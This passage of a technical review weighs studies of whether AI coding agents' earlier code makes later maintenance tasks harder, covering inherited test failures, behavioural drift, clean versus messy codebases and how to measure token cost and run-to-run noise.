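- how many other parts of the program depended on it
- how well it matched the project's habits about which files change together

The property that stood out was the overlap between the functions the earlier change had touched and those the next task needed. When the overlap was greater, the agent was more likely to succeed where it had failed from the developers' code, with odds 2.2 times higher for each standard deviation of overlap. It also used 14% fewer tokens. Nobody can act on this in advance, because measuring the overlap requires the next patch.

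None of the six properties predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task, and Pan and colleagues take this as further evidence against code debt. The evidence is weak because there were only 36 cases of hindrance, some of them surely due to luck, so the estimates are imprecise. For cognitive complexity, the interval runs from about a tenth of the odds of hindrance to five times the odds, so the data fit a large harmful effect as well as they fit none. The agent's code also helped less often when its earlier change was more complex relative to the developers'. This is a small sign that structure matters, although with 24 estimates one or two will look meaningful by chance.

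Pan and colleagues also describe a case where code that passes its tests seems to cause trouble later, in `parse_crontab`, a library that reads schedules in the format of the Unix tool cron. The first task was to make the library run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once, at the top of the file, as another name for its replacement. The agent edited only the parts of one method, `next`, that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for the first two steps. At a later step, the agent had to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because the program used `xrange` without defining it.

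Pan and colleagues' explanation for this apparent shortcut conflicts with their experiment's design. They write that later commits from the project had added the code that uses xrange. Under their protocol, though, the agent's codebase should contain only the original code and the agent's own changes, and the replay leaves out the commits between the selected steps. The lines do appear in the project's own source file, Carlson's *crontab.py* (2011), but that doesn't explain how they got into the agent's version.

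If someone merged those lines in, the failure comes from putting code written for one version of a file into another without checking it. A programmer who wrote them on top of the agent's version would have seen the error on the first run. One of the undefined uses is also inside `next`, the method the first task was about, so the first step's tests would presumably fail on this starting code too. The case would then be an inherited test failure, not an example of code debt. It's best to leave it out of the argument until the discrepancy is cleared up.

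### Failing tests or bad structure

Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind lies mainly in failing tests, and that code which passes its tests is no harder to maintain. The first claim is well supported, because nearly all of the loss occurs where tests already fail. But the split doesn't prove that the failing tests cause all of that loss. A badly organised codebase can make an agent fail the earlier tests and also make the next task harder, so some of the 7.6 points may come from code debt rather than from the bugs themselves.

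The group without failures has the opposite problem, because a case enters it only if the agent did well earlier. These were easier projects or easier stretches of work. Even when they started from the developers' code, agents solved 54.3% of the steps in this group and only 23.7% in the other. An agent that solves an easy task correctly has less occasion to write tangled code, so this group is poorly suited to measuring the damage such code does.

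The same selection distorts studies that have no reference-history runs. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that grow over several stages, agents solved the next stage 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% after failing one. SWE-Maintain has a similar gap of about 55 points under the strict score when agents continue from their own code. But 31 of those points remain when agents start from the developers' code, where their earlier failures cannot have affected the result.

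Cuadron and Gupta's experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) avoids much of the selection. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. In one part of the study, the agent retried each request until its code passed the hidden tests, so a mistake removed a project from the comparison only if the agent never corrected it. Cuadron and Gupta then compared success on the next request starting from this verified agent code with success starting from the developers' code.

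Across eleven models, the difference ran from −3.6 to +0.8 points, with an average loss of about one point, close to the 1.1 points that Pan and colleagues found on the new task alone. For three models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), the loss was 3 to 4 points and the interval excluded zero. So code debt has a measurable effect on some agents, even when all the tests pass. The loss in points understates this effect because the success rates are so high. Opus 5 solved 94.8% of requests from the developers' code and 91.2% from its own, so its failures rose by more than two thirds, from 5.2% to 8.8%.

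Cuadron and Gupta also confirm that unrepaired mistakes do more harm than this. After a mistake that nobody pointed out, agents failed the next request's own tests 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the developers' code. In another part of the study, they told the agent that its work had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. When the repair succeeded, the agent failed the next request no more often than it did on verified code. This is stronger evidence than a split into groups that the mistakes themselves are to blame, because the repair changes the faulty behaviour but leaves most of the agent's code in place. Some selection bias remains, since agents probably repair the simpler mistakes in the cleaner code.

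The small size of the changes limits what we can learn about structure from SWE-Maintain. The median patch is 17 lines, so by step 3 an agent has typically added only a few dozen lines to a codebase whose modules and interfaces all come from the developers. In SlopCodeBench, the agent designs the whole program, and its early decisions could make the searcher hard to extend. SWE-Maintain's small patches leave little room for such decisions. The developers' side of the comparison also lacks their tidying, which makes the agent's code look better. Even if an agent adds little debt in two small patches, a program it designed from scratch could still have a lot.

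The share of inherited failures, however, is probably higher than in ordinary use. Teams usually keep a feature's tests in the repository, where the next agent can run them. In SWE-Maintain the earlier tests stay hidden, so an agent has no direct way to notice that it broke something two steps ago. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests of all earlier tasks after every change. Agents would then catch some of these mistakes at the step that caused them, and the 14.0-point loss should shrink. Any structural debt in the code would remain and make up a larger share of the remaining loss.

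A third starting codebase would separate the effect of inherited failures from that of code debt. Before a later step, researchers could make the smallest edits to the agent's code that get the failing tests to pass, leave its structure alone, and have the agent do the step from this version as well. The improvement over starting from the unrepaired code would measure the effect of the inherited failures. The remaining gap to the results from the developers' code would measure the code debt, this time with the hard cases included.

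## Inserting one agent-written piece into human code

SWE-Maintain reveals little about code that works but is awkward to extend, because its agents made small changes and many of the later tasks were in other parts of the project. Patel and colleagues' framework, CodeThread, puts the agent's code where the next change has to go. Agents rewrote a few functions of a human codebase, and the new functions passed the existing tests. However, the share of follow-on tasks the agents solved was about five percentage points lower with the new functions than with the originals.

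### How CodeThread builds the two versions

The raw material is four existing benchmarks drawn from real projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or a feature request), the code as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue, their fix, and two sets of tests, one for existing behaviour and one for the issue. Patel and colleagues turn each task into two steps for the agent, restoring deleted functions and then resolving the issue. The procedure has three stages:

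1. They delete the bodies of some functions in the code that the issue concerns, but keep the signatures, meaning the names and parameters. A language model that can see the original code writes an instruction for restoring what is missing.
2. The agent fills in the bodies. Its version stays in the study only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails all the tests for the issue.
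3. The same agent receives the original issue twice, once on the human version and once on the version with its own functions. A run counts as a success if both sets of tests pass.

The new tests have to fail at the second stage so that no agent version starts with the next task already done.

The agent has little freedom when it restores the functions, because the instruction covers arguments, return values, exceptions and edge cases, and even outlines the implementation. Humans also chose the functions' boundaries, so any harm from agent code in this experiment comes from inside those functions, which average 3.5 per task.

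Of the 1,687 benchmark tasks, 1,377 suited the method. They come from 78 projects in 10 languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every task once from each version. The filter removed many tasks. The full results cover only 754 of the 1,377 for MiniMax and 704 for GLM, although Patel and colleagues write that the filter keeps a large majority.

### Fewer solved issues, with exceptions

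Different models passed the filter on different tasks, so the main comparison uses only the issues common to all four. Each cell gives the percentage of issues solved starting from the human version, then from the agent version.

| Benchmark (shared issues) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
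| SWE-Bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual consist of bug fixes, FeatBench of new features, and SWE-Bench Pro of longer changes that often span several files. The largest drop, 13.1 points for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, amounts to 34 of 259 issues. The agent version did as well as the human one or better in four of the sixteen comparisons, but the gains were small. With the agent version, GPT-5 solved one more issue on Multilingual and two more on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude solved one more on FeatBench. Each FeatBench issue is worth 6.25 points, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there is only two issues.

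The full results, including the issues that not all models share, cover about 2,560 pairs of runs. The agents solved about 53% of the issues when they started from the human version and 48% when they started from the agent version. Two thirds of this net loss comes from SWE-Bench Pro, and nearly half of it comes from GLM. GLM lost about 9 points overall, and GPT-5 lost about 1.

In 454 pairs, the agent solved the issue from only one of the two versions, and in 292 of these (64.3%) it was the human version. If both versions were equally likely to succeed, the expected number would be about 227, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the human version is ahead by six standard deviations. As in SWE-Maintain, that figure overstates the certainty, because the models worked on many of the same issues. If the models' results were perfectly correlated, the lead would shrink to about three standard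 deviations. Issues from the same project may also resemble each other, and more than half of the pairs come from the 11 projects in SWE-Bench Pro. The most likely explanation is still that the agent-written piece causes a real average disadvantage for these models and benchmarks. The disadvantage is modest, since the two runs had the same outcome in more than 80% of the pairs.

The individual cells of the table are much less reliable. Unlike SWE-Maintain at its first step, CodeThread has no control in which an agent does the same issue twice from identical code. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was often around 1.5. With 99 tasks instead of 500, the same noise would give the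 difference between two runs a standard deviation of about 5 points. None of the four drops on SWE-bench Verified would mean much alone, though pooling all the pairs averages out much of this noise.

### What predicts which version wins

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that separate the pairs won by the human version from those won by the agent version. They fitted a logistic regression to the 405 discordant pairs with complete data:

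log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + terms for the model and the benchmark

Here p is the probability that the human version is the one that led to a solution. For each property x, a one-unit increase multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(β), the odds ratio.

Eight of the twelve properties compare the two codebases on standard measures of complexity and size, after the first step and after the second. Two measure how much the two later patches overlap in the files and functions they edit. One is the difficulty of the issue, measured by how often the other three models solved it. The last is whether the agent's functions check their inputs or handle errors differently from the originals.

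| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks or error handling differ | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Later patch adds more lines on the agent version | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models solve the issue more often | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| Agent's functions have higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent's functions have higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |

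An odds ratio of 1.83 would raise the human version's share of wins from, say, 60% to 73%. The ratio applies only to discordant pairs, so it doesn't show how often changed checks make any difference. The twelve properties together explain little of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069.

None of the complexity measures predicted the direction, which fits the weak link between erosion and later cost in SlopCodeBench. Complexity could still matter, because the intervals allow for sizeable effects either way and the regression holds the size of the later patch constant. If tangled functions do harm by making the agent write a longer patch, this adjustment hides part of the harm. Trouble may also lengthen the patch, since a struggling agent tends to keep adding code. The result for easier issues may be because success on a hard issue is mostly luck with either version, while failure on an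 easy one requires a specific obstacle.

### Changed input checks and error handling

The changes in input checks and error handling are the only significant predictor that points to something specific in the agent's code. They are one part of what Patel and colleagues call behavioural drift. This group covers cases where the agent adds or removes a check that stops the function early, silently substitutes a default for a missing value, or raises or catches different exceptions. A language model assigned the labels. A person who reviewed 50 of them, and could see the model's reasoning, agreed in 48 cases on whether the drift belonged to this group. Labels from a second model gave an odds ratio of 1.70.

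In one of their examples, the original function in a Go program stores the latest heartbeat (a signal that a service is still running) when no error has occurred. The agent's function returned without storing it, and a test of the follow-on issue later found an empty date. In another example, the agent gave a menu option in a TypeScript interface a "disabled" property that the original lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. When the follow-on issue called for another option, the agent gave it the same property, and all nine follow-up tests failed.

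These look like ordinary bugs that the existing tests missed. They are closer to inherited test failures whose tests nobody had written yet than to Cunningham's debt, where the code works but is hard to change.

Newer models have similar habits. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, gave eight models tasks in which the code or the request made a precaution unnecessary, for instance because invalid input could not occur. The agents took needless precautions, including extra checks and fallbacks, in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took successful patches by 18 models, removed one piece at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the agents' code changes were unnecessary for passing the tests. Of the unnecessary changes the researchers could probe, 89% altered the program's behaviour, for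 example by raising or swallowing an exception.

By the same test, about 14% of the changes in developers' patches were also unnecessary. The ranking of agents and developers reverses when Goel and colleagues also count a change as needed if it matches the developers' behaviour, but that measure favours developers by design. CodeThread's drift measure also favours developers, because it uses the human version as the standard and only the agent can depart from it.

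To find out how often drift caused a failure, Patel and colleagues had a model examine 262 discordant pairs. In each pair, the human version passed and the agent's functions differed from the originals in more than style. These differences included other kinds of drift, such as a changed return value. The drift was still there after the second step in 86% of the pairs. The model attributed the failing test to drift in 54 pairs (20.6%) and to something else in 74.4%.

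Nobody removed the drift and ran the agent again, so the only evidence for the 54 cases is the model's reading of the patches and test output. If all of them would have succeeded without the drift, the overall loss would fall from about 5 points to about 3. The true reduction could be smaller, because the agent version may have won some of its 162 pairs only because the drift happened to help.

### What could favour the human version

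A model may have seen the human code during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. A memorised fix fits the original human code around it. When the agent's own functions replace that code, the agent has to adapt the fix, and the extra difficulty would look like poor maintainability.

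*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this bias. In its experiment, an agent rewrote the code that the developers' fix changes, making it look different but behave the same. As in CodeThread, each rewrite had to pass the old tests and still fail the new ones. The rewrites lowered three models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 1.2, 2.2 and 2.8 points. CodeThread's loss on that benchmark, over all its pairs, is about 3 points. Much of CodeThread's loss could therefore come from replacing familiar code with unfamiliar code, whoever wrote the replacement. The experiment doesn't isolate familiarity completely, because an agent wrote these rewrites too and may have introduced drift of its own.

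Chen and colleagues also disguised whole projects, mainly by renaming files, functions and classes, which lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On 110 tasks newer than the model they tested, the same disguise did not lower the score, as expected if the earlier drop came from hiding projects the model already knew. But the model solved only 19 of those tasks either way, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

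Training exposure probably can't explain most of CodeThread's result, because the losses are largest on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found much less memorisation. No model could reproduce a complete fix from that benchmark word for word.

SWE-Bench Pro has a different weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that estimated about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the issue never mentions. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, both runs fail and the comparison is not biased. But the human code may contain clues to what a test requires, such as the type of an exception or the name of a new function, and the agent's own version may lack them. The agent's patch can then fail even though it would have satisfied the person who reported the issue.

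The filter on the first step makes agent code look better by discarding versions that break old tests, and worse by discarding versions that already resolve the issue. Many of the issues are bugs in the functions that the agent has to restore, so when an agent writes them correctly the first time, the filter removes its version from the comparison. The remaining agent code is of middling quality, since it passes the old tests but still contains the bug.

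Some of the drift may come from the instructions. Patel and colleagues print an example for a function in the astronomy library Astropy. The instruction requires an error when two inputs have incompatible shapes, but its four implementation steps, written by a model that could see the original code, don't include that check. An agent that follows the instruction closely might add the check, and the study would count the result as the agent's drift.

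A person extending the code by hand would be much less likely to remember the developers' fix, but Patel and colleagues did not study human developers because they could not feasibly recruit enough of them. The closest evidence is *Echoes of AI* (2025), which had 151 solutions to realistic programming tasks, nearly all by professional developers. It found no clear evidence that code written with AI assistants is more efficient to extend by hand, and no sign of harm in measures of the code itself. People using assistants wrote the original code in that study, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

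### Why SWE-Maintain shows no such loss

Every agent version in CodeThread passes the old tests, so its results are best compared with the SWE-Maintain cases that had no inherited failures. In those cases, Pan and colleagues found a change of −1.1 points on the new task, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6.

Chance might explain part of the gap between the studies, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the four models' results in CodeThread were perfectly correlated, the interval around its 5-point loss would run from about −8 to −2, and a true loss of 3 points would fit both studies. But CodeThread also requires the tests of existing behaviour to keep passing, so its scoring is closer to SWE-Maintain's strict score. On that score, Pan and colleagues' interval excludes a loss of more than half a point.

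The position of the agent's code is a more promising explanation. In CodeThread, the next change modifies the functions the agent wrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later steps don't depend on the earlier ones, and 78 change no file that an earlier developer patch had changed. Suppose agent code lowers the score by 5 points when the next change modifies it, and has no effect otherwise. If 40% of the later steps modified agent code, the average loss would be 2 points, well inside SWE-Maintain's interval.

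This seems to contradict a finding from SWE-Maintain that agents were more likely to benefit from their own code when it overlapped with the functions that the next task needed. However, Pan and colleagues measured this overlap relative to the developers' change, so a high value can mean that the agent had already done some of the groundwork for the next task. CodeThread's filter limits this advantage. Overlap may also have raised the odds that the agent's code hindered the next task, by a factor of about 1.4, although the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.8. Both effects could be real, since code that the next task has to change is more likely to affect it, for better or worse.

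The studies also used different tasks and models. A developer patch in SWE-Maintain typically changes one file, while the later patches in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 10.7 functions in 5.2 files. Larger changes depend on more of the surrounding code, so hidden differences are more likely to affect them. The choice of model matters at least as much. If Patel and colleagues had tested only GPT-5, they would have found a loss of about 1 point, the same as in SWE-Maintain.

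Incomplete tests may connect the two results. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated extra tests to compare agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. They found that 29.6% of the agent patches behaved differently, and they estimated from a sample that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. Wrong patches can pass partly because the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed for that fix.

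This gap in the tests probably matters more in CodeThread. In SWE-Maintain, an agent adds a small piece of new behaviour, and the hidden tests target that piece. In CodeThread, it has to reproduce existing functions, including every special case added over the years. The tests come with a later change to that code, so they may not cover everything the functions do, and more faults can go undetected. On this reading, the two studies' results largely agree: wrong behaviour in the inherited code causes much of the harm, and CodeThread includes faults that no existing test reveals.

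### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would keep CodeThread's swap and add two more versions of the same functions. The first would be the agent's version, with its behaviour corrected to match the original and its structure unchanged. Tests like those of Wang and colleagues could find where the behaviour differs. A programmer who has seen neither the original code nor the next issue would write the second version, which would then be corrected in the same way. The issues should come from private projects, or from projects newer than the models' training data.

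If the loss disappears once the agent's version is corrected to behave like the original, drift caused it. If both corrected versions still do worse than the original, the original has an advantage unrelated to agents, such as tests that fit its details. The result would show code debt only if the agent's corrected version also does worse than the programmer's.

To explain the gap with SWE-Maintain, the experiment would also need to vary where the next change is made. Models from both studies would attempt two issues on each version, one that requires changing the swapped functions and one that requires changing code elsewhere in the project. Repeated runs from identical human code would measure how much results vary by chance. At CodeThread's rate of discordant pairs, each comparison would need roughly 1,600 pairs of runs, each pair on a different issue, for an 80% chance of detecting a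 3-point loss. Repeating runs on each issue would average out some of the chance variation, so fewer issues would be needed.

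## Measuring extra cost when the code behaves the same

An agent can pass the same tests starting from either of two codebases but do much more work in one of them. Measuring this extra work requires two codebases that behave the same but differ in structure, and many runs on each, because the amount of work an agent does varies widely even on identical code.

### Units of effort

Most studies count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Output tokens include the model's reasoning and commands as well as everything else it writes. Input tokens are what it reads, and they make up most of the total because the agent resends the whole conversation at every turn (one exchange between the model and its tools). If the agent opens a long file early in a run, that file counts again at each later turn.

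Other counts help explain where the tokens went. The number of turns before the first edit shows how long the agent explored. The number of lines edited grows when the agent has to make the same correction in several copies. Researchers also count revisits, where the agent reopens a file it has already edited, often to check its work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each task of SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive runs of a task had far more repeated views and edits of the same file.

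How often an agent re-reads code depends on its tools as well as on the code. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) that Mini-SWE-Agent often re-reads code around an edit because it edits through shell commands that show little of the result. Claude Code has an editing tool that displays the updated code. About half of its redundant reads happened when the main agent opened code that a helper agent had already read. Revisit counts are therefore only comparable between runs of the same agent system.

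Money is an unreliable unit for this measurement because two runs with equal token counts can have very different bills, for reasons unrelated to the code. Providers keep recently sent text in a cache and charge less for reading it again. At the prices used in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), a token read from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, and a token written to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary price. The cache lasts five minutes. If a slow test suite or a busy server keeps the agent waiting longer, the provider may have to process the same text again, at up to 12.5 times the price of reading it from the cache.

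A token count can mislead too if it covers only part of a run. Weinberger and Hozez tested a tool that shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. The most aggressive version cut the tokens in that output by 38.4%, yet the bill rose by 6.8%. An agent that misses something it needs may search again or run more tests, and every extra turn resends the whole conversation. The safest record is the number of tokens of each type over the whole run, including those used by any helper agents, so that readers can apply their own prices.

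### Clean and messy versions of the same program

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) measures agents' effort on six pairs of repositories. The two versions in a pair have the same architecture, dependencies and tested behaviour, but one is messier. This comparison resembles the one with a refactored reference described earlier, except that the agent didn't write the messy version in earlier steps, so the result concerns messy code in general.

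They measure mess by the number of issues found by SonarQube, a program that checks code against a list of rules. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. They also chose the repositories and wrote the tasks, so any bias in those choices would affect the results.

Three of the pairs started from private SonarSource codebases that were already clean. An agent made them worse by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. The other three started from public projects with many issues (commons-bcel, genie and ckan), which an agent cleaned up. In both cases, the agent reran the tests as it worked. The model can't have memorised the private codebases, because it can't have trained on them.

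Degrading the private codebases raised their cognitive complexity per line by between 22% and more than sixfold. Cleaning the public ones lowered it by only 5 to 9%, because splitting a complex function into smaller ones mostly moves complexity between functions. Passing the same tests doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, as CodeThread's drift showed, so the two versions in a pair may differ in more than structure.

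The 33 tasks fall into three groups. Fourteen require changes in two or more modules, and 13 go through a "hotspot", a single dense method or class. The other six are calibration tasks, simple changes in places where the two versions are identical. Task descriptions include only what a user could observe, so the agent has to find the right code itself. In one genie task, the agent has to add a label that records the stage at which a job failed to launch. A reference solution had to pass the hidden tests on both versions, and the unchanged code had to fail them. Trivedi and Schmitt placed all but the calibration tasks where the versions differ most, so an average request would probably show a smaller effect.

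Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did each task ten times on each version, 660 runs in all. The table shows the results on the cleaner code relative to the messier code.

| Tasks | Hidden tests passed (points) | Input tokens | Files read | Revisits | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | −0.9 | −7.1% | +3.2% | −33.8% | −3.2% |
| 14 multi-module | −2.6 | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% | +2.2% |
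| 13 hotspot | +0.1 | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% | −9.3% |
| 6 calibration | 0.0 | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% | +12.0% |

The agent passed about 92% of the hidden tests on either version, but it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens on the cleaner code. The reduction came from the multi-module tasks, where the agent opened about as many files on both versions but went back to edited files half as often on the cleaner one. The hotspot tasks showed no reduction in input tokens. Nothing should differ in the calibration row, so its −75% is noise, and it comes from three re-reads in one task.

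Two tasks suggest why cleaning helps in some places and not in others. In commons-bcel, a Java library for working with compiled code, the agent had to add a note to each line of a printed listing. The messy version handled every type of instruction in two methods, each several hundred lines long. The cleaned version replaced each with a short method that calls about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens and edited 31% fewer lines. In genie, the task was to cap the number of active jobs on a cluster. The cleanup had added helpers around the launch code but left the main logic unchanged. The agent had more methods to read but could not find its target any faster, and it used 8% more input tokens.

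The versions also differed in their comments. In one pair, the clean version had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messy one. Comments can point an agent to the right place or just give it more to read, so Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs and ran the tasks again, five times per version. In the two pairs whose comments were already similar, the difference in input tokens barely changed. In the other two, the clean version had used about 1% more tokens than the messy one, but now used 8.5% fewer in one pair and 18% fewer in the other. Part of the 18% difference comes from shorter files, and 13% remains after adjusting for length.

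Comments therefore don't explain the clean code's advantage, and they may have hidden some of it. Trivedi and Schmitt decline to draw the second conclusion because evening out the comments took a lot of manual work and the runs vary a lot.

### How many runs a 10% effect needs

Among ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. In one ckan task, the ten runs on the clean version used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

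This spread is enough to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Token counts are skewed, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and the lowest averages 3.08 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a single run is therefore about

σ = ln(2.5) / 3.08 ≈ 0.30

or roughly 30% up or down. Bai and colleagues' data give a similar figure. The most expensive of their four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, which implies a σ of about 0.34.

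A 10% saving is a difference of ln(0.9), or about −0.105. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs on each version of one task is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.105² ≈ 128

Ten runs per version are enough to reliably detect a saving on a single task only if it is about 31% or more. The 35% saving in commons-bcel is well beyond what noise would explain, although Trivedi and Schmitt picked it as an example from many tasks. The 8% increase in genie could easily be noise. For the ckan task with the widest spread, detecting a 10% difference would take about 600 runs per version.

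Other studies of repeated runs also estimate that similarly large numbers of runs are needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling coding agents apart on one task takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement in a benchmark score takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

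Repeating one task many times doesn't show what happens on others. Across the 27 tasks outside the calibration group, the clean version used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more. It used fewer in 16 tasks and more in 11, and 27 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 44% of the time.

We can use the same method to separate real disagreement between tasks from chance. The range from −47% to +44% implies a standard deviation across tasks of about 0.25 on the log scale. With ten runs per version, chance alone would produce about 0.13. The effect of cleaning therefore really does vary from task to task, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. With that much variation, this is what it takes to detect an average saving of 10%:

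| Runs per version of each task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 160 | about 320 |
| 3 | about 75 | about 450 |
| 10 | about 45 | about 900 |
| Unlimited | about 31 | – |

Running new tasks is a better use of compute than repeating existing ones, though someone has to write the new tasks. A few repeats still help estimate the noise.

Trivedi and Schmitt argue that their totals hold because they pool hundreds of runs. Pooling reduces the noise between runs, leaving an uncertainty of about 5 points either way around the 7.1% saving, so the clean code probably did save tokens on these particular tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, the uncertainty is about 9 points either way, so the average saving could be zero. Both figures are rough, and the real uncertainty may be larger because a few tasks that used many tokens account for a large share of the totals. *Shortening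 agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) uses a better method to get the interval, calculating the difference for each task and then resampling whole tasks.

The result for revisits looks stronger. The agent made 7% to 69% fewer revisits on the clean version of each of the six repositories. All six would agree by chance about 3% of the time, but the study has ten measures, so one of them could show this much agreement by chance.

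Even if the 7% is real, it is small next to the 2.2-fold rise in cost per checkpoint that Orlanski and colleagues recorded.

### The expensive runs that drop out

Before averaging, Trivedi and Schmitt removed runs that were more than 50% away from their group's median, 9.7% of the total. With a σ of 0.30, this filter should remove almost exactly that share, and nearly nine in ten of the removed runs should be above the median. If messy code occasionally makes an agent do far more work, the filter would hide it. A study should report results with and without the removed runs.

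Comparing effort only where both runs succeed, as the ratio R does, causes a similar problem. For example, Pan and colleagues found a 3% difference in tokens, but that figure covers only 16% of their pairs.

Medical researchers call this problem truncation by death. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of a trial that compares knee surgery with other treatment and measures pain after a year. If surgery raises the risk of dying, the survivors in the two groups may no longer be similar, and comparing their pain can give the wrong answer. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* explains that a comparison of survivors is meant to estimate the effect on patients who would survive under either treatment. The comparison would be biased if, for instance, one treatment kept frail patients alive.

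Pairing helps with coding agents because it compares the same steps from both codebases. But the comparison still covers only the steps that the agent can solve from both. Suppose an agent solves 100 steps from the reference codebase, using 1 million tokens on each. From its own codebase, it solves 60 of those steps with the same number of tokens. Its early code makes the other 40 harder. It solves 10 of them using 2 million tokens each and fails the other 30 after using 3 million each.

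On the 70 steps the agent solved from both codebases, it used 14% more tokens when starting from its own code (80 million) than from the reference (70 million). The median step showed no difference. Over all 100 steps, it used 70% more tokens when starting from its own code (170 million, compared with 100 million from the reference).

### Cost per solved task

One way to keep the failures in is to calculate how much an agent spends for each solution it delivers. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as

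cost per solved task = mean cost of an attempt / success rate

If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, it needs two on average, so a solution costs twice as much as an attempt.

An agent can average the same number of tokens per run on two codebases but use more tokens per solution on one of them. Suppose it averages 2 million tokens per run, counting failed runs, whether it starts from its own code or the reference code. If it solves the task in 80% of runs from the reference code and 50% of runs from its own, it uses 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 million tokens per solution from the reference code and 2 / 0.5 = 4 million from its own, or 60% more.

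Researchers disagree about whether to combine success rate and cost per run into one figure. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the cost of completed runs separately from the cost of failed ones, on the grounds that an average over both describes neither. Its median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and its median completed run used 81,510, so the cost of completed runs alone leaves out a lot. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) includes failed runs because whoever deploys the agent has to pay for them. Including them makes more sense for measuring inherited cost, since early code can add to later work by causing failures. But the success rate and the mean cost per run should appear next to the combined figure, so that readers can tell whether the agent failed more often or each run cost more.

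The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can tell which ones succeeded. A user without the hidden tests also has to pay for checking the results. If the agent never succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost. The result also depends on the researchers' limit on the length of a run, which caps the cost of a failed run. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) notes the same weakness in a similar measure for optimisation algorithms. Doubling the limit could make a codebase on which the agent often fails look much worse, even if no additional run succeeds, so a study should state its limit.

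### What an observational study can add

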